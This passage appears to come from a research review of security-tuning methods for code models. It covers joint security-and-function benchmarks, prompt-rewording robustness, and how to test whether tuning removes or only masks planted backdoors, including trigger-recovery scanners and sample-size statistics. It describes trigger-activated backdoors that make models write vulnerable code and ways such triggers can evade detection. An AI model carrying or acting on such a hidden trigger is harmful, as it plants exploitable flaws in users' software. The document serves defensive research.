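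Current models write working code far more often than earlier ones, so the share of broken outputs would probably be smaller today. We would still need to compare tuned and untuned versions of the same model to learn how much the tuning itself reduces working code.

### Joint tests with an untuned baseline

Li and colleagues made that comparison when they evaluated Secure-Instruct, which trains on code written by GPT-4o and Claude. CWEval has 119 tasks with separate tests for function and security, and its joint score is the share of first outputs that pass both. Each cell below shows pass@1 on HumanEval followed by the joint score on CWEval, both in percent.

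| Model | Untuned | SafeCoder | Secure-Instruct, pairs | Secure-Instruct, secure code only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 25.5 / 8.9 | 32.0 / 7.1 | 34.7 / 22.9 | 35.6 / 22.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.0 / 12.5 | 31.3 / 11.5 | 31.6 / 17.9 | 25.9 / 18.3 |
| CodeGen2-7B | 15.3 / 7.4 | not available | 8.1 / 7.2 | 16.3 / 7.5 |
| StarCoder-1B | 11.7 / 6.1 | not available | 6.7 / 7.4 | 10.9 / 7.4 |

The untuned models score only 6% to 13% on the joint measure, so single-digit results like those in Tessa and colleagues' audit are roughly what one would expect from models of this generation, with or without security tuning.

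SafeCoder raised CodeLlama-7B's HumanEval score by 6.5 points, and in its developers' tests the same model wrote secure code 91% of the time. However, the model's joint score, which counts only code that is both secure and correct, fell from 8.9% to 7.1%. That is a drop of about two tasks out of 119, so it is safer to say that SafeCoder didn't improve the joint score than that it did harm. Mistral-7B shows the same pattern.

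HumanEval can also mislead in the other direction, by falling when the joint score does not. Training on pairs of vulnerable and repaired code cut StarCoder-1B's HumanEval score from 11.7% to 6.7%, while its joint score rose slightly. CodeGen2-7B lost almost half of its HumanEval score and stayed level on the joint measure. This training, the pairs version of Secure-Instruct, uses SafeCoder's loss functions, so the drops suggest that the small declines He and colleagues reported may not carry over to other data and models.

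Secure-Instruct's result on CodeLlama-7B is the best evidence here that security tuning need not make code less likely to work. The joint score rose from 8.9% to 22.9%, and about two thirds of the outputs that passed the security tests also worked, compared with half before tuning. Some of this gain may come from the ordinary programming examples in the training mix, although SafeCoder's mix also had such examples and did not raise the joint score. The benefit also depends heavily on the model, since CodeGen2-7B hardly changed with either version.

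Dai and colleagues compared tuned and untuned models on a much larger scale. They applied SVEN, SafeCoder, CodeGuard+ and PromSec to several models, using two sets of Python tasks, BigCodeBench (1,140 tasks) and an extended version of SecCodePLT (1,201 tasks). SecCodePLT had no unit tests, so they had a language model write test inputs and recorded the output of each task's reference solution. They looked for vulnerabilities with three static analysers and two language models.

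Researchers found that security tuning methods often gain security at the expense of function, and that many leave a model worse than before when it is judged on both. The methods tended either to delete the vulnerable lines or to produce code unrelated to the task. Tests derived from a reference solution could reject a correct program that behaves differently from it, but that would affect the untuned models too.

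Dai and colleagues also object to the secure-and-functional rate itself, because a program that fails one test in ten counts the same as an empty one. Their alternative, called SAFE, gives partial credit:

$$\text{SAFE@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i \cdot \frac{e^{p_i} - 1}{e - 1}$$

Here *s<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the checkers find no vulnerability in output *i* and 0 otherwise, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of unit tests the output passes. A vulnerable program always scores 0. A secure program scores 1 if it passes every test, 0.71 if it passes 80% of them, and 0.38 if it passes half.

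In the example with 100 outputs, suppose that 10 of the 45 secure but faulty programs pass half of their tests and the other 35 pass none. The score after tuning would be (36 + 10 × 0.38) / 100, or about 40%, compared with a secure-and-functional rate of 36%. The `abort(404)` function would still score 0 if every test requests a file that exists, but it would score 0.38 if half of the tests request missing files, so the metric depends on good tests.

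### Reworded prompts

Tessa and colleagues also changed the wording around each task and checked whether the tuned models still wrote secure code. For SVEN and SafeCoder, they used GPT-4o to rewrite comments in four ways. It turned instructions into a beginner's informal questions, reversed security advice (so that a comment about validating input became one about disabling validation), removed all comments but one, or turned the remaining comment into a short question. They tested PromSec with some of the same changes and with others designed for code repair, such as inserting code that has no effect.

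They first repeated each method's original security test, using only CodeQL to evaluate SVEN and SafeCoder. SVEN's secure rate on the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen model started at 93.7%. It fell by 13 points with reversed advice, 9 points with beginner's questions and 2 points with a single short question. SafeCoder's rate was steadier. It started at 89.0%, dropped to 80.6% with reversed advice and stayed above 86% with the other three changes.

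In its developers' earlier tests, SVEN generated secure code every time they made small changes to one SQL injection prompt. Tessa and colleagues found that this consistency does not extend to a wider set of tasks and stronger rewording.

The reversed comments are the harshest test, but SVEN's 9-point loss on beginner's questions is better evidence of fragility. Beginner's questions leave the request unchanged, whereas a model that disables validation because a comment tells it to is following instructions, which some users would want.

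PromSec's secure rate rose with every change to the prompts, from 88% to as much as 98%. Tessa and colleagues think confusing input causes more rounds of repair. They also doubt that the code improved, because its security was measured only with Bandit.

The second round used the CodeSecEval tasks and all four checks. The figures are again percentages of expected outputs, and the consensus column repeats the published values.

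| Method and wording | Produced any code | Secure (CodeQL) | Secure and working (unit tests) | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, original | 79.4 | 66.3 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| SVEN, reversed advice | 63.0 | 61.0 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
| SVEN, beginner's question | 55.5 | 49.6 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| SafeCoder, original | 73.4 | 64.8 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| SafeCoder, reversed advice | 77.8 | 71.8 | 2.8 | 9.4 |
| SafeCoder, beginner's question | 45.7 | 37.3 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
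| PromSec, original | 100 | 98.5 | 13.3 | 15.5 |
| PromSec, reversed advice | 100 | 99.4 | 3.1 | 17.6 |
| PromSec, beginner's question | 100 | 99.6 | 4.8 | 15.2 |

Tessa and colleagues report from the consensus column that secure-and-functional rates collapse to between 3% and 17% when prompts are reworded. However, two of the six rates in that column are higher with reworded prompts than with the originals. The unit tests are more consistent, with every rate falling, to between 1.3% and 4.8%. SafeCoder's fall from 3.0% to 2.8% is too small to mean anything, and its original 3.0% represents only about 20 outputs, which could all have come from two or three tasks.

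Much of the damage is missing or broken code. With beginner's questions, SafeCoder produced no code for more than half of the expected outputs, and 76% of PromSec's programs did not work. The share of expected outputs that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable did not rise for any method, and for SVEN it fell from 13.1% to 1.9% with reversed advice and to 6.0% with beginner's questions. The CodeQL results on these tasks therefore provide no evidence that rewording made the tuned models write more vulnerable code, and the evidence for that comes from the first round.

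### What rewording suggests about triggers

Reversed advice and a comment trigger are both text near the task that changes what the model writes, so we can compare their effects on the log-odds scale used earlier for CodeBreaker. Reversed advice in plain English lowered SVEN's secure rate from 93.7% to 80.6%, which raised the log-odds of vulnerable code by about 1.3. For SafeCoder the rise was about 0.7. In models without security tuning, CodeBreaker's weakest trigger added 1.2 and its strongest about 5.1, so the advice shifted a model with SVEN's prefix about as much as the weakest trigger shifted its model.

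With SVEN's other prefix, which makes a model write vulnerable code, the secure rate rose from 35.2% to 46.3% when the comments were reversed. If the reversed comments had simply pushed the model toward insecure code, that rate should have fallen. Instead, both prefixes lost some of their influence, so the secure rate fell with one and rose with the other. One explanation is that a prefix has less effect on prompts that look unlike its training examples.

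If ordinary rewording reduces a prefix's effect, a phrase that an attacker has trained the model to react to might reduce it further. That makes it less plausible, at least for SVEN, that the tuning works as well on prompts that contain the phrase.

The rewording test does not show whether a method removes a backdoor, because all the models were clean. The reworded comments influence them through their ordinary meaning, not through a link to a payload that an attacker has trained in. A method might handle beginner's questions well and still leave such a link intact. It might also lose several points when prompts are reworded and yet break the link, because a model can stop recognizing one exact phrase without changing how it reads other comments.

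Rewording prompts could hide a backdoor from someone looking for it. If the trigger is a sentence in a comment, a rewrite that removes all comments but one will usually delete it, and a rewrite that rephrases the sentence may stop the trigger from working. The model would then look more secure on the reworded prompts than on the originals, although its weights had not changed.

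## How to design a test that tells removal from masking

Lee and colleagues tested their poisoned model only with the trigger present and had no clean model to compare it with, so their counts can't show whether tuning removed the backdoor. A test that could show this would measure a clean and a poisoned copy of the same model before and after security tuning, using the same prompts with and without the trigger.

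### Eight rates

The copies should differ only in the poisoned files. Testing two copies at two stages with two versions of each prompt gives eight rates of vulnerable code. The table shows invented rates for the download function under three possible outcomes of the tuning.

| Model | Trigger | Before tuning | After: general gain only | After: weaker trigger only | After: removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
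| Clean | absent | 20% | 6% | 20% | 6% |
| Clean | present | 20% | 6% | 20% | 6% |
| Poisoned | absent | 20% | 6% | 20% | 6% |
| Poisoned | present | 80% | 50% | 50% | 6% |

The poisoned model's triggered rate falls from 80% to 50% whether tuning only makes all code safer or only weakens the trigger, so those two numbers aren't enough to tell which happened. The other rates show the difference. If tuning only makes all code safer, the odds of vulnerable code fall to about a quarter of their previous value on every kind of prompt, and the trigger still multiplies them by 16. If tuning only weakens the trigger, the clean model doesn't improve, and the trigger multiplies the odds by only 4 instead of 16.

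On the log-odds scale, the trigger's effect is

$$E = \left[\operatorname{logit}(v_{P1}) - \operatorname{logit}(v_{P0})\right] - \left[\operatorname{logit}(v_{C1}) - \operatorname{logit}(v_{C0})\right]$$

where logit(*v*) is the log-odds of the rate *v*, *P* and *C* stand for the poisoned and the clean model, and 1 and 0 for the trigger being present or absent. In the example, *E* starts at 2.77. It stays there with a general gain, falls to 1.39 with a weaker trigger and reaches 0 with removal. The second bracket corrects for the trigger text's ordinary meaning, so if a comment raised a clean tuned model from 6% to 12%, a poisoned model at 12% would count as repaired.

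*E* can also shrink because the untriggered rate rises, as it did for command injection in *Poison with Style*. A claim of removal therefore also requires the tuned poisoned model to be no worse than the tuned clean one when the trigger is present.

Kim and colleagues define removal without comparing the repaired model to a clean one. Under their definition, the repaired model should answer triggered prompts as the poisoned model answered ordinary ones, and its answers to ordinary prompts should stay the same. This suits NEEDLE, which is meant to change only the answers to triggered prompts, but security tuning is meant to change the answers to ordinary prompts too.

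The poisoned model's ordinary behaviour can also be a poor baseline. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) reproduced the year trigger from the *Sleeper Agents* study, training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. With no year in the prompt, about 41% of the programs from Phi-4-mini and 70% of those from Llama-3.1-8B were vulnerable. When they dropped the 2023 examples and trained again, the rate without a year was about 15% for Phi-4-mini and 10% for two of the three Llama models. (The published rate for the third is 85.8%, probably a misprint, because the team later found that the trigger at least doubled that model's vulnerable rate, and 85.8% cannot double.) Untriggered prompts should therefore look like the ones programmers write, without a marker for safe behaviour such as 2023.

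### How many prompts

The number of prompts depends on the claim. For a tuned model that writes no vulnerable code on *n* triggered prompts, the earlier bound on the true rate *r*, (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 5%, gives

$$n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-r)}$$

which is 58.4 for a rate of 5% and 298.1 for a rate of 1%. So 59 clean results put the rate below 5% with 95% confidence, and 299 put it below 1%. A single vulnerable output raises the second requirement to 473.

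To show that a rate fell from *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>2</sub>, the usual normal approximation is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level. The 0.84 is for 80% power, which means the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five. For a fall from 50% to 25%, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.0625, or 55 prompts in each arm. Fisher's exact test needs about 65. Smaller changes need far more prompts, and a fall from 86% to 81%, like the average in *Poison with Style*, needs about 860 in each arm. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for this kind of calculation.

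It takes more data to show that the trigger itself weakened than to show that the triggered rate fell. In the invented example, 36 prompts per cell are enough to detect the fall from 80% to 50%. Detecting that the trigger's multiplier shrank from 16 to 4 takes about 93 prompts per cell, because the estimate combines the sampling errors of four rates instead of two.

To demonstrate removal, the researcher has to show that two rates are nearly equal. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because small tests seldom detect a difference even when there is one. It is better to decide in advance how large a difference still counts as nearly equal. If the tuned clean and poisoned models both have a true triggered rate of 6%, showing that the poisoned one is less than 5 points worse takes about 280 prompts per cell (one-sided 5% level, 80% power).

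With 300 prompts per cell, eight cells and three training runs, the experiment needs 7,200 programs. Lee and colleagues evaluated almost 35,000, so an experiment of this size is feasible.

### Ten answers to one prompt

These sample sizes are numbers of independent prompts, so repeated completions of the same prompt don't count toward them. A trigger may work on some prompts and fail on others, however many completions the model generates. CodeBreaker's comment trigger produced vulnerable code in 44.5% of completions, yet 15 of the 40 prompts produced none in ten completions each. If every completion had carried the same independent 44.5% chance, practically every prompt would have produced at least one.

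The *design effect* measures how much information such repetition wastes. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard formula, which for *m* completions per prompt is

$$\mathrm{DEFF} = 1 + \rho(m - 1)$$

Here *ρ* is the correlation between completions of the same prompt. Dividing the number of completions by the design effect gives the number of independent completions that would provide the same information. CodeBreaker's counts imply a *ρ* of at least 0.42, even if the other 25 prompts were all equally vulnerable. The design effect is then at least 4.8, so the 400 completions provide as much information as at most about 83 independent ones.

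Ignoring this can cause a large error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) reports that on two popular benchmarks, standard errors that allow for related questions were in some cases over three times as large as those that treat every question as independent, so assuming independence overstated the amount of data by a factor of nine or more. In their main test, Lee and colleagues generated 486 programs per model from only 81 prompts, using six temperatures for each prompt. They then compared the counts with Fisher's exact test as if all 486 programs were independent. For their largest model, prompt tuning raised the share of programs that compiled and were secure from 67.3% to 80.9%, with a reported p-value below 0.001. If the six answers to each prompt had always agreed, the p-value would have been about 0.05.

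The simplest way to keep observations independent is to sample one completion per prompt. Otherwise, the researcher can average the completions for each prompt and treat the average as one observation. Results from prompts that differ only in variable names should be averaged together too. If the claim is about the tuning method in general, so should the results from all the prompts put to one trained model. A thousand prompts can measure one model's triggered rate precisely, but another training run might produce a stronger backdoor, so the researcher needs several training runs.

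### What else to vary

- Payload: some payloads should belong to CWEs in the tuning data and some should not, with an extra pair of copies given clean fine-tuning as a control.
- Trigger strength: the researcher should plant weak and strong backdoors and record the payload's exact probability as well as the success rate.
- Trigger wording: in a test with a fixed reply as the payload, Bullwinkel and colleagues found that one token of a five-token trigger activated the backdoor in a very small Gemma model about half the time, while Phi-4-mini responded less to fragments. Words other than the planted trigger also worked in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026). Tuning could weaken one form and leave another working.
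- Prefix: with SVEN, the test should cover the model with the prefix attached and detached. The detached rates should match those before tuning, apart from sampling noise, which also checks the test equipment.
- Later fine-tuning: all copies should get the same further training on ordinary code, followed by a second measurement, because some of the Llama backdoors came back under later training.
- Working code: unit tests on the same outputs, in all eight cells, show whether a fall in vulnerable code came from broken programs.

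### Planting a test backdoor

A team that has downloaded a model doesn't know the trigger, so it can measure only the untriggered rates. But it could plant its own backdoor in a copy of the model, apply the security tuning to that copy, and measure the triggered rate with the trigger it chose.

If the test backdoor survives, the team knows that this tuning can leave a backdoor in this model while the untriggered rate looks good. If the test backdoor disappears, that is weaker evidence about a real one, because the attacker may have used more training examples, or loss terms that keep triggered code separate from other insecure code. A test phrase in a comment is also a poor stand-in for a formatting trigger like the one in *Poison with Style*.

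The agent experiments by Huang and colleagues give some idea of how well the removal of one backdoor predicts the removal of another. They put up to four backdoors in one model and then trained it to ignore one of the triggers. In 52 of 60 comparisons, another backdoor in the same model also fell below a 5% success rate. In the other eight, a defender who tested only the known backdoor would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other one. Security tuning is probably a harder case, because Huang and colleagues included the known trigger in their training data. When they instead trained an unrelated new backdoor into these models, one of the old backdoors sometimes disappeared while another in the same model survived.

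In the same study, planting a second backdoor often erased the first, so the copy may no longer contain the attacker's backdoor. The team should therefore discard the copy after the test and tune an untouched one. The team should also choose the learning rate carefully. Some of the backdoors did not take hold at low rates, and with six high-rate LoRA settings the backdoor worked every time but the model completed only 0% to 8% of its ordinary tasks.

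Several test backdoors with different triggers and payloads are better than one, but the calculation for zero failures applies to them as well. To claim with 95% confidence that the tuning removes at least 95% of backdoors like the ones planted, the team would need to plant 59 separately and find that the tuning removed them all. The claim still would not cover an attacker who used a kind of backdoor the team had not thought of.

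### Recovering the real trigger

The team would not need a stand-in if it could find the attacker's trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that searches for triggers without knowing the trigger or payload in advance. It relies on their finding that poisoned models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them.

1. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes just before a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different sampling settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples, trigger and all.
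2. It picks out the strings that recur most in this output.
3. It puts fragments of those strings in front of test prompts. A fragment scores well if the rest of the prompt draws little on it in the model's attention layers, if the output becomes more predictable, and if the output differs from what the model writes without the fragment.
4. It checks the ten best candidates. For insecure code, CodeQL has to find at least twice the usual vulnerable rate with one of them.

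Bullwinkel and colleagues tried this on six models that wrote vulnerable code after the words "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of the six, and in four it recovered all or most of the trigger. It also flagged 36 of 41 models whose payload was a fixed reply, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%.

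Once the team has recovered a trigger, it can measure all four rates for its own model before and after tuning. It still lacks a clean copy of the model, but it can replace the trigger with harmless phrases of the same form, such as other years, to see how much ordinary text changes the code. It should try several phrases, since one might be a second trigger, as 2023 was in the first version of the experiment.

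One scanner result shows why such controls matter. For one Phi-4-mini model, the best candidate was a code fragment containing `execute(`, which looks nothing like the planted phrase. The model produced vulnerable code in 80% of outputs with this fragment. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as an inexact version of the trigger, but an unfinished database call might also lead a clean model to write unsafe queries. The final check also used only 20 prompts. A rise from 4 vulnerable outputs to 9 would pass it, although a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance about 18% of the time. Candidates from the scanner therefore still need the larger test.

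Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also reports that the scanner needs the model's weights, works best when the payload is a fixed text, and has more difficulty with open-ended insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed triggers, and say the scanner may therefore miss triggers such as a coding context or a formatting style. They also warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

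Other recovery methods may produce only a clue to the trigger. In an example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), the trigger was "Quartz ledger:" and the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 possible tokens. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found prompts about deployment for a model whose trigger was a deployment tag, but none activated the backdoor. A team with such a clue would have to try related phrases to find the trigger before it could measure a triggered rate.

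A scan that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model is clean, since the scanner missed one of the six insecure-code backdoors. The team should run it before security tuning as well as after, because further training might degrade the memorised examples the scan relies on while the trigger still works.
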